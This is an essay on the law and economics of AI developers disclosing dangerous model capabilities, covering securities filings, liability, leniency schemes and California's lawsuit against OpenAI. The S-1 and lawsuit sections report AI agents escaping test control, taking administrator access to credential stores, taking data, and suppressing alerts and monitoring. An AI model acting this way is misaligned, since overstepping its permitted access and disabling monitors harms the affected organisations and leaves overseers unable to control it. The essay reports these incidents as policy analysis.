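Secrets can also leak from a developer itself, so it should consider how much a notice adds to that existing risk. Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*, which relays a New York Times report based on two sources, describes how a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their latest technologies. The hacker, who got in early in 2023, did not reach the systems where the company builds and houses its AI. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. The breach became public in July 2024.

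Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system* reports that OpenAI's executives saw no need to tell anyone about the breach, mainly because the hacker had taken no user or partner data and the company saw no threat to national security. Fortune (2024) adds that OpenAI did not believe the hacker had links to a foreign government. The breach led one employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, to send the board a memo about the company's security.

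Neither reason involves competitors, so the case is poor evidence that fear of rivals keeps companies quiet. It is better evidence of how a company decides alone whether the government needs to know. The FBI is better placed than an AI laboratory to find out whether a hacker works for a foreign state, but OpenAI relied on its own judgment about this when it decided not to call the FBI. The state laws passed since then would probably not have changed the outcome, because the hacker took no model weights and nobody was hurt.

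### Telling different people different things

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers can limit the damage by giving each recipient only the detail it needs, an approach it calls *differential disclosure*. Under the paper's voluntary scheme, governments, participating developers and independent experts would receive different parts of the same report.

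| Information | Government | Participating rivals and independent experts |
|---|---|---|
| Model design, training methods, data and computing power | Yes | No |
| Test results and evidence of dangerous capabilities | Yes, but perhaps only some agencies | Yes |
| Safeguards and security practices | Yes | Yes |
| Name of the developer, if it would damage the company's reputation | Yes | Can be left out |

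A report on a safety incident, for example, would describe the hazardous use without revealing how the company trained the model. Officials can likewise limit what they share outside the scheme. If they ask a DNA-synthesis company to screen its orders more strictly, they have to tell it what to look for, but they don't have to say whose model prompted the request.

The scheme protects recipes much better than it protects the fact that a model has a dangerous capability. Participating rivals would see evidence of that fact, which is all the rival in the $400 million example needed. Leaving out the developer's name helps little if everyone can guess who is ahead, and Kolt and colleagues accept that readers may infer the name from the tests. They also admit that some information belongs in two rows, since a technique for aligning a model can make it both safer and more capable.

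To prevent free-riding, the scheme would share information only with developers that contribute. Companies that are behind would benefit from this exchange, but the leader would usually reveal more than it learned. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers could pay a deposit on joining and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. This would discourage members from leaving or withholding information, but it would give the leader no reason to join.

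#### The industry's own agreement

Some competitors already share this kind of information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that members of the Forum, an industry body, signed in March 2025. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are taking part in the pilot, but xAI is not listed.

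The agreement covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into a model, and "capabilities of concern", which include help with biological weapons and offensive hacking. Members may use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to design evaluations or improve safeguards. That rule is easier to apply to documents than to what researchers remember, such as the fact that a rival's model has done something theirs has not.

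The Forum reports that the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements at member firms. If so, fear of rivals does not prevent all disclosure. Members may still withhold whatever would help a competitor most, so the agreement is weaker evidence of how they treat their most valuable findings.

In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments, so six competitors could learn of a dangerous capability before any official did. The Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties or triggers a duty to report, and it advises governments to keep sharing between companies separate from mandatory reporting. This separation is sensible if the companies would otherwise share nothing, but it also means that a finding could circulate among most of the industry without the government knowing.

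### One fact, several audiences

Sometimes a developer cannot choose its audience. A public statement that a model is dangerously good at hacking may alarm officials, help rivals and please investors. In 1989 the economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons studied when a speaker will be honest with two audiences that cannot check its claims. They found that adding a second audience can make an honest statement impossible, or can make possible an honest statement that neither audience would have believed in private.

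Suppose a developer's model is either dangerous or ordinary. The table shows what the developer gains or loses, in millions of dollars, if an audience believes the model is dangerous rather than ordinary. Officials' reaction costs the developer less when the model really is dangerous, because the developer then benefits from their help.

| Who believes it | Model is dangerous | Model is ordinary |
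|---|---|---|
| Investors | +50 | +50 |
| Officials | −40 | −60 |
| Investors and officials | +10 | −10 |
| Investors, officials and rivals | −20 | −40 |

In private meetings, every developer would tell investors that it has a dangerous model and tell officials that it doesn't, so neither audience would learn anything. But if both audiences hear the same statement, only a developer with a dangerous model gains by claiming to have one, so both can believe the claim. If rivals also hear the claim, and this lowers the developer's payoff by 30, even a developer with a dangerous model would rather deny having one.

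In this example, a confidential notice costs the developer $40 million, compared with $20 million for a public one, because the developer gives up the reward from investors. Confidentiality would cost less only if rivals would do more than $50 million of damage.

If officials and investors can check the test results, lying no longer works, but a developer has more reason to stay silent than it would with only one of these audiences. Unraveling, the process that pushes developers to disclose, depends on silence looking bad. If officials suspect a silent developer of hiding a dangerous model, investors may conclude that the model is powerful, which gives the developer less reason to speak.

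Paul Newman and Richard Sansing examined a related case in 1993, in which a firm wants to inform its shareholders without attracting a new competitor. The firm may end up giving a vague report to both. Similarly, an AI company that announces "increased capability in biology" hints at progress to investors and gives rivals little to copy.

### What a stock-market listing changes

A company must disclose more specific information when it sells shares to the public. WJLTA's *The LLM Public Offering* (2026) explains that the registration statement for a first sale, called an S-1, must cover whatever a reasonable investor would consider important in deciding whether to buy. It must also list the main risks and explain how each affects the company.

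The test concerns the investment, so a fact can reveal a serious danger without being material. The restriction in the previous section's example would have cost a developer $200 million, or 0.01 percent of a company worth $2 trillion. A restriction that cut Anthropic's sales by a quarter for three weeks would be harder to leave out. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 revenue at $16.8 billion, so the loss would be nearly $1 billion.

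A listed company does not have to publish every material fact as soon as it learns it. It must report some events quickly. For example, it has four business days to report a cybersecurity incident after deciding that the incident is material. A new dangerous capability is not one of these events, and a confidential notice to an agency does not by itself oblige the company to tell its shareholders. But a company that has told officials its model can do something dangerous will find it hard to describe that capability to investors as only a future possibility.

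#### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales. The public version followed on October 26. So for almost five months, the SEC had a draft that competitors could not read.

Anthropic described some dangers plainly in its public filing. It told investors that its most capable models had already shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that four models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials,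 changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic also warned in the filing that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned may decline.

Anthropic sent the filing to the SEC, a government body, so the sentence about weapons is technically a notice of a dangerous capability. The notice is vague because it refers to "our most capable models" without identifying a model or explaining what it can do. The SEC is also responsible for protecting investors rather than stopping biological attacks.

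It is hard to tell how much Anthropic disclosed only because securities law required it. Nolan did not find the warnings surprising from a company that had long spoken openly about such risks. Mills calls the filing unusually candid, whereas Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the danger to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it contains little about risks to everyone else. These readings are compatible, because a company can tell investors far more than is usual and still leave out what a public-health official would want to know.

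Anthropic's IPO suggests that a developer can admit to dangerous capabilities, at least in general terms, without scaring investors away. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reports that the shares opened on November 19 at $111.50, against an offer price of $83. Buyers had been able to read the warnings for more than three weeks before trading began, so the jump does not mean that the warnings pleased anyone.

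Investors care about how officials react. After the export controls in June, Fortune (2026) quoted the cloud-computing analyst David Linthicum on the threat to the share sale: "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk." *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's filing warned its position on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". The table above omits this link between officials and investors because it treats the audiences as independent. If the prospect of a restriction cut the investors' reward from $50 million to $30 million, a public statement would no longer be profitable, even with no rivals listening.

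Shareholders who would prefer silence have limited power over Anthropic. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests alongside a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. The co-founders' company holds 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, and an independent trust elects most of the board. Anthropic's directors could therefore defend a costly notice more easily than the directors of an ordinary listed company.

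## Does telling the government reduce or increase a developer's legal exposure?

People harmed by a developer's model may sue the developer, as shareholders might, and a notice to the government would be evidence in the case. The notice would help the developer show that it tried to prevent the harm, but it would also help the people suing prove that the developer knew of the danger and when.

### What knowledge changes in court

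Many claims over an AI accident would rest on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Reasonable care depends on the risks the company knew or should have known about. American judges sometimes apply a rule from a 1947 case about a drifting barge, under which a company should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm.

Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million and would prevent a $10 billion disaster. If the company has good reason to put the chance of disaster at one in 100,000, the expected harm is $100,000 and it can skip the safeguard. If its tests then raise the chance to one in 100, the expected harm is $100 million, and skipping the safeguard is negligent. The test results create the duty to add the safeguard, whether or not the company tells anyone. But a plaintiff who has the company's notice to the government needs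 no other evidence of what the company believed.

Under product-liability law, even a careful seller can sometimes be liable for a defective product, but claims about a bad design or a missing warning usually depend on what the seller could have foreseen. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. If it is, a confidential notice to an agency would be a weak defense to a claim about a missing warning, because the seller's duty is to warn the people who use the product. Even an agency's approval may not protect the seller. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court upheld a patient's award against a drugmaker over a label that the federal drug regulator had approved.

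A developer's knowledge of a danger matters most for punitive damages, which courts add to compensation as punishment. California allows them for malice, which includes conscious disregard for other people's safety. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford over the Pinto, a car whose weak fuel system had shown up in Ford's own crash tests. A notice to the government would prove that an AI developer knew of a danger, but telling officials and adding safeguards is also good evidence that the developer did not disregard it. A developer that told officials and then released the model unchanged would have a much weaker defense.

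A company that doesn't tell the government about a danger may still have its knowledge used against it in court, because plaintiffs can demand its internal documents. Two claims against OpenAI, for example, don't depend on the company having told a government anything. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of suppressing and ignoring internal safety warnings about ChatGPT. A woman's lawsuit says OpenAI knew that the user stalking her was dangerous, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

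An example shows when a notice adds to the exposure. Suppose, as before, that a model has a 2 percent chance of contributing to a $10 billion disaster, that the developer would pay a tenth of the damage, and that a useful notice halves the chance. Suppose also that a court would add $2 billion in punitive damages if the plaintiffs proved that the developer knew of the danger and did nothing to make its model safer. If the developer stays silent, the plaintiffs have an 80 percent chance of proving this from internal documents.

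| What the developer does | Chance of disaster | Average payment if it happens | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent and adds no safeguards | 2% | $2.6 billion | $52 million |
| Gives notice, but neither it nor officials act | 2% | $3 billion | $60 million |
| Gives notice, and only officials act | 1% | $3 billion | $30 million |
| Gives notice, officials act, and it adds safeguards | 1% | $1 billion | $10 million |

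In this example, giving notice increases the developer's exposure only if nobody acts on it. That conclusion depends on the 80 percent chance that the plaintiffs find the internal documents. If they would almost never find them, silence would cost an expected $20 million, and a notice that only officials acted on would increase the exposure.

Lawyers also have reason for caution because, in most federal courts, a company that gives an agency its lawyers' analysis loses the right to withhold it from private plaintiffs. A developer can avoid the problem by sending test results instead of legal advice, but its lawyers will want time to separate the two.

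### When a lower fine is enough

Governments can try to offset these worries by treating companies that come forward more leniently. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell set out the standard model in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). A company has broken a rule. If it stays silent, the government catches it with probability q, the detection probability, and imposes a fine F. If it reports itself, it pays a reduced fine r for certain. A company that cares only about its average payment reports if

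r ≤ qF

If a company that stays silent has a 10% chance of being fined $10 million, its expected fine is $1 million, so it reports if the reduced fine for reporting is no more than that.

The discount does not make breaking the rule any more attractive, because a company deciding whether to break it expects to pay $1 million both before and after the reform. The government saves money because it no longer has to investigate the companies that report. Companies that dislike risk also gain, because they face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. Robert Innes added in 1999 that early reports let violators clean up damage sooner, which can justify a bigger discount.

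In this basic model, the fine is all that a company loses by reporting. An AI developer also faces a loss L from a delay or restriction, which follows only if the government knows about the capability. The developer then reports if

r + L ≤ q(F + L)

or, after rearranging,

r ≤ qF − (1 − q)L

With the same q and F, the highest acceptable fine falls from $1 million to $100,000 if L is $1 million. If L is above about $1.1 million, the developer stays silent even if the government forgives the whole fine. If L is $200 million, reporting costs $200 million and silence has an expected cost of $21 million, so the government would have to pay the developer $179 million to report.

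Forgiveness could work in the $200 million case if the probability of detection rose from 10 percent to about 95 percent, or if the fine for silence rose to $1.8 billion. The government could also restrict a model less severely when the company reports the capability than when the government finds it. That would lower L only for companies that report, but it depends on officials keeping a promise they are tempted to break.

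### California's million-dollar cap

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for large developers that fail to report a critical safety incident, fail to publish or send a required document, break their own safety frameworks, or make certain false or misleading statements about risk. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

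Legislators had considered much larger penalties. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* compares the final law with an earlier bill that set penalties of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model with a computing cost of $500 million, the maximum for a first violation would be $50 million.

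In the earlier example, the expected cost was $60 million for telling the government and $240 million for being found out, so telling was cheaper if the probability of detection was above 25 percent. If a law required the developer to report the capability and imposed a fine only for silence, the size of the fine would matter little unless it was comparable to the cost of a restriction.

| Fine for silence | Telling is cheaper if the detection probability is above |
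|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| $1 million (SB 53's maximum) | 24.9% |
| $10 million (the earlier maximum) | 24% |
| $50 million (10 percent of a $500 million computing cost) | 20.7% |
| $1.2 billion | 4.2% |

The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue for developers of general-purpose models. A company with revenue of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion.

Even SB 53's small fine does not apply to silence about a capability that has harmed nobody and involves no deception. F in the inequality is then zero, so there is no fine to discount. Where the law does require a report, it does not reduce the fine for a company that comes forward.

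SB 53 exempts companies' reports from public-records law, but it does not stop anyone from using a report as evidence against the company in court. It also leaves existing legal remedies in place. The emergency office can send reports to the attorney general, who is also the official who sues.

A developer can also create legal exposure through its own safety framework. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reported in February that OpenAI denied breaking the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. If a company's framework promises extra safeguards at a certain level of capability, announcing that a model has reached that level helps critics claim that the company broke the law by not adding them. But the law protects statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, so a developer should not be penalized under it for an honest notice that later proves mistaken.

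### Two programs that reward confession

The best evidence that leniency can work comes from price-fixing. In August 1993 the US Justice Department began to guarantee that the first member of a cartel to confess would escape prosecution if no investigation had started. Leniency had previously been at prosecutors' discretion. After the change, applications rose from about one a year to about one a month.

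Leniency can bring more confessions without reducing the number of cartels, and hidden cartels can't be counted. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), Nathan Miller instead looked for leniency's effects in the number of cartels discovered over time. If leniency makes cartels easier to catch, discoveries should rise immediately. If it also discourages new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level, because there are fewer left to find. Miller found both patterns in 20 years of federal cartel cases. Using a model, he estimated that the detection rate rose by 62 percent and the rate of cartel formation fell by 59 percent. These estimates depend on assumptions about how cartels form and collapse, so the rise and fall in discoveries is stronger evidence.

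Cartel members confess partly because they fear that another member will confess first. Each member therefore faces a high probability of detection, and only the first to confess is sure of the reward. A developer that finds a biological capability in its own model has no accomplice who could confess first, although an employee might report it. If leniency raised the probability of detection by Miller's 62 percent, from 10 percent to about 16 percent, the developer in the $200 million example would still stay silent.

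Leniency from prosecutors was not enough protection for a cartel member that confessed, because its victims could still use the confession to sue for three times their losses. In 2004 Congress limited a confessing company's liability to the actual damage if the company helped the victims with their case.

The environmental program is closer to a single company reporting on itself. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, a company that finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and fixes it can avoid the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the offense. A company without systematic checks can have that part cut by 75 percent. The agency can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rule.

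*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Michael Toffel and Jodi Short, 2011) compared facilities that reported violations under the program with similar facilities that did not, before and after the reports. Regulators afterwards shifted inspections away from the facilities that reported, and those facilities' compliance and environmental performance improved, so the lighter treatment seems to have been deserved. However, companies chose whether to report, and managers who already planned to clean up may have been the most likely to do so. Matching similar facilities reduces that problem but cannot remove it.

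An earlier study by Alexander Pfaff and Chris William Sanchirico, *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), was less encouraging. It found that the violations companies reported under the policy were typically minor compared with those regulators found themselves, and more often concerned paperwork than emissions. The inequality predicts this, since a company loses little by admitting that it filed a form late. The policy also excludes violations that caused serious harm or may have created an imminent and substantial danger. An AI program with the same exclusion would offer nothing to the developers whose warnings a government most needs.

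### Protecting the report itself

Congress has also tried to encourage disclosure by limiting how anyone can use what companies disclose. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits over sharing technical details of cyber threats with the government and one another, if they follow its rules. Information a company gives the federal government under the act is exempt from public-records requests, and the company keeps any legal privilege it had over that information. Regulators generally cannot use the information to bring an enforcement action over the company's lawful activities.

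The protection covers the sharing itself but leaves a company liable for careless security. That makes the statute a good model for a law on AI notices, because people with claims against a developer would lose only the use of the notice. They could still sue and use internal documents to prove what the developer knew.

An AI developer can already use the act to report a software flaw that a model discovers, because the flaw fits the act's definition of a threat indicator. The definition less clearly covers a general statement that the model can find thousands of flaws, and it does not cover a finding that the model can help with a biological weapon.

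The act has also lapsed at least once. It expired on October 1, 2025, when Congress failed to renew it. A spending law revived it that November until the end of January 2026, and another extended it to September 30, 2026. Unless Congress extended it again, it has since expired. Information that companies shared while the act was in force remains protected, but a lawyer advising on a new notice has to check whether the act is in force at the time.

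### Bills that trade protection for openness

Several proposals would go further and protect a developer from liability for the harm itself. U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced one of them, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act), in June 2025. It covers errors by AI systems that licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in their work. According to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*, a developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the model, and a model specification, which sets out how it should behave. The developer would also have to explain the model's limits and known failures to professionals. Her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) says that this is not blanket immunity and that professionals stay responsible for their advice.

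An early version of California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify models as safe enough. Certification would have given the developer a defense in lawsuits over injuries or property damage.

The liability shield in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* came closest to covering the catastrophes that concern governments. A frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. It could qualify by publishing a safety protocol, following it before release, and publishing a transparency report, or by agreeing to be bound by EU safety requirements.

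| Proposal | Protection | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (federal) | Immunity for errors when professionals use the system | Publish a model card and specification, and document limits | Still in committee in June 2026 |
| SB 813 (California, early version) | Defense against claims of injury or property damage | Certification by an approved private body | Did not become law in 2025 |
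| SB 3444 (Illinois) | No liability for critical harms, unless intentional or reckless | Publish and follow a safety protocol, and publish a transparency report | Returned to the Assignments committee in May 2026 |

None of these conditions requires a developer to tell a government about a new danger. SB 3444 might even have discouraged it. A developer that reported a biological capability and then released the model would have given plaintiffs evidence of recklessness, and a reckless developer would have lost the bill's protection from liability. A developer that published general documents and avoided putting a clear finding in writing would have faced less legal risk.

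The main objection to liability shields is that developers protected by them would take less care. Suppose a safeguard costs $30 million and would lower a developer's expected damages by $50 million. A developer that has to pay those damages would buy the safeguard, but an immune developer would save $30 million by leaving it out, unless the safeguard were a condition of immunity. Under SB 3444, the developer would have written its own protocol, so it could have left out expensive safeguards as long as the protocol met the bill's basic requirements.

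Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass. Fortune described the bill as backed by OpenAI. A rival bill, SB 3261, would have created an incident-reporting system and made developers liable for certain harms to children. The Illinois General Assembly sent SB 3444 back to committee on May 22, and the state enacted SB 315 that summer instead.

Supporters of liability shields can reply that unlimited liability for a rare disaster may drive useful products off the market without making the remaining ones much safer, since no developer could pay for a large enough catastrophe. This argument may justify a limit on damages or a duty to insure. It is a weaker reason to let publishing the right documents excuse a developer from damages it could afford to pay.

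Proposals in Congress in autumn 2026 tended to favour more liability for developers. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. In October, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A duty of care would make a company's knowledge matter more, because a court would have to ask what a careful developer would have done with the test results.

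### California's suit against OpenAI

California was the first big test of how a state treats a developer's disclosures. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August 2026 into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. His office served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco on November 16.

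The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled its tests. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

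California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other incidents from the complaint: agents took data from Australian government websites, and some gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys. OpenAI warned dozens of organizations that its agents had entered their systems, and in some cases the agents had reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

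The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The state says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) focuses on this accusation.

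OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified affected organizations, strengthened safeguards across its research systems, and set up a framework for finding and disclosing more cases of misalignment. OpenAI also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. This response does not directly address the charge that it withheld details of most of the 80 incidents. No court has ruled on the allegations.

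#### Old laws and larger penalties

The complaint is based on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisance. Both are much older than SB 53, which did not require OpenAI to report the attack. A developer can therefore meet every reporting deadline in the AI statutes and still be sued under other laws.

The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up the profits from them, and pay $2,500 for each violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000 for each defendant. But California courts can count each misleading statement as a separate violation. In a case about pelvic implants, Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million for more than 200,000 violations at $1,250 each. Giving up profits and changing its practices could cost OpenAI even more than the penalties.

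Other states can bring their own cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate but coordinated suits that eight states filed against OpenAI on October 14. Those suits concern harm to ChatGPT's users, particularly children, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). They would probably have gone ahead whatever OpenAI told officials about hacking, but they show how little a promise of leniency from one state would protect a company. If California forgave a company that reported a danger, the other 49 states and every private plaintiff could still sue over it.

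### What another company's lawyers would conclude

Much of the material in the California complaint comes from OpenAI itself. The figure of 80 came from the company. Boone reports that Bonta also cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The state also uses OpenAI's years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that the company understood the danger. After reading the complaint, a cautious lawyer might advise a client to publish less, keep fewer counts, and answer investigators as narrowly as the law allows.

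That would be poor advice once an incident is public. Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret. A state that is already investigating can also ask a court to enforce a subpoena, so a company that stonewalls risks the penalty for doing so and may have to hand over the details anyway. If the allegations are right, OpenAI seems to have chosen a bad middle course by giving the state an alarming number without the details that might have shown most of the 80 cases to be minor. The state then put the number in its complaint.

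In the suit, the state also challenges OpenAI's alleged public assurances that its tests ran under strict control. A lawyer could reasonably conclude that reassuring the public carries more legal risk than admitting problems. If a company had said from the start that its agents sometimes escaped and that it was still working on the problem, the state would have a weaker deception claim, though its claim that the tests were dangerous would survive.

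Neither lesson fully applies to a developer that finds a biological capability in an unreleased model. OpenAI gave the state its figure after an attack, during an investigation. It is uncertain how Bonta would treat a company that came forward before anyone was hurt, and SB 53 contains no guarantees for such a company. Its lawyers would have to weigh the written record that disclosure would create against a lawsuit that might never be filed. They are more likely to be blamed if that record is used in court than credited for helping to prevent a disaster.

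A company's lawyers might still let it give notice, but choose the recipient carefully. In Illinois, incident reports go directly to the attorney general, who can sue. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models and has no comparable role in state consumer law, so a lawyer would probably prefer to send a warning there, even though the Commerce Department, which oversees the center, can restrict the model. A state that also wanted to receive the warning could bar its attorney general from using a voluntary notice as evidence, while still letting the underlying facts be proved by other means.

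## Can a developer avoid giving clear notice by not testing or by speaking vaguely?

A developer whose lawyers worry about the record a notice would create can limit that record by avoiding tests that would produce a clear finding, or by reporting a finding too vaguely for officials to act on.

### When a duty to report discourages testing

Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite's *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) models a seller that can choose whether to test its product. The test is free, and buyers cannot see whether the seller has run it. If disclosure is voluntary, a silent seller cannot prove that it never ran the test, so buyers assume that it did and disliked the result. The seller therefore does best to test the product and disclose the result.

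When a law punishes sellers for hiding test results, buyers believe that a silent seller has not tested, and they treat its product as average. In the example of five developers with risk levels from 1 to 5, buyers would estimate a silent developer's risk at 3. A developer that tested and reported its result could receive any estimate from 1 to 5, but these also average 3, so it would gain nothing on average by testing. Even a small expense for testing, or a particular dread of the worst result, would then be enough to deter it.

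In Steven Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), testing costs some sellers more than others, and buyers cannot see the cost. A seller with bad news can therefore pass for one that found the test too expensive, much as informed companies pass for uninformed ones in Dye's model. Testing is attractive when disclosure is voluntary, because the seller can use a good result and withhold a bad one. Shavell concluded that sellers then test more than is worthwhile for society, and that a duty to disclose usefully restrains them. But his model covers only effects on the buyer and seller. A dangerous AI capability threatens people who never bought anything, so excessive testing is unlikely to be a problem.

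Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell applied the idea to hazardous products in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). When disclosure is mandatory, consumers learn more from each test that firms run, but firms run fewer tests. Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better, depending on which effect is larger, and the same is true if firms are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was, so it gains nothing by hiding risks from customers, and the two rules lead to the same result. Strict liability works less well for an AI developer that could not pay for a catastrophe.

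A duty can backfire, as an example shows. Suppose 100 developers each have a new model, and 20 of the models have a dangerous capability, though nobody knows which. A reliable test would cost $2 million for each of 50 developers, who have ten of the dangerous models, and $30 million for each of the rest. A developer that shows officials a clean result gains $20 million, perhaps from cautious customers, while one that reports a dangerous capability loses $100 million to a restriction. Officials leave silent developers alone because they cannot tell which ones have dangerous models.

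A developer with the cheap test pays $2 million for an 80 percent chance of gaining $20 million. If disclosure is voluntary, the developer can hide a bad result, so testing is worth 0.8 × 20 − 2, or $14 million. If the law requires every developer that tests to report the result, and developers obey it, a bad result costs $100 million. Testing is then worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 2, a loss of $6 million. Developers with the expensive test lose money by testing under either rule.

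| Rule | Developers that test | Clean results shown | Dangerous capabilities found | Dangerous capabilities reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Mandatory disclosure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The duty produces no warnings, and officials lose the 40 clean results. Ten developers also don't learn that they should guard their models more closely. The outcome depends on how harshly officials treat a report. If a restriction cost less than $70 million, the 50 developers would test even under the duty, and officials would get ten warnings.

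American chemical regulation had a similar design for decades. Under a 1976 law, a manufacturer had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency about evidence that a chemical posed a substantial risk, but it did not have to test a new chemical before selling it. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office reported the agency's estimate that only about 15 percent of companies' notices about new chemicals included health or safety test data. Testing is expensive, so the reporting duty may explain only part of the lack of data. In 2016 Congress made it easier for the agency to order tests.

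### What deliberate ignorance would look like

A leading AI developer that ran no safety tests would attract attention. It could stay ignorant less conspicuously by running weak or late tests, setting high thresholds for what counts as dangerous, or not examining its internal practices.

A weak test understates what a model can do. To avoid this, testers use *elicitation*, drawing out the model's full ability with good prompts, tools and repeated attempts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies. Seven stated an intention to elicit full capabilities, and nine specified when or how often the company would test. The policies of xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA did neither.

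Even a company with both commitments can fall short of them. The update log for Anthropic's safety framework (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 review of the company's first year under the framework. According to the review, some evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic had also finished its most recent round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that staff had rushed tests to meet the shorter one.

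Anthropic published these lapses itself, judged that they posed minimal risk, and began tracking the gaps in elicitation, so it does not seem to have been trying to stay ignorant. But a company with worse motives could test less often and give the same explanation, and an outsider would struggle to tell the difference.

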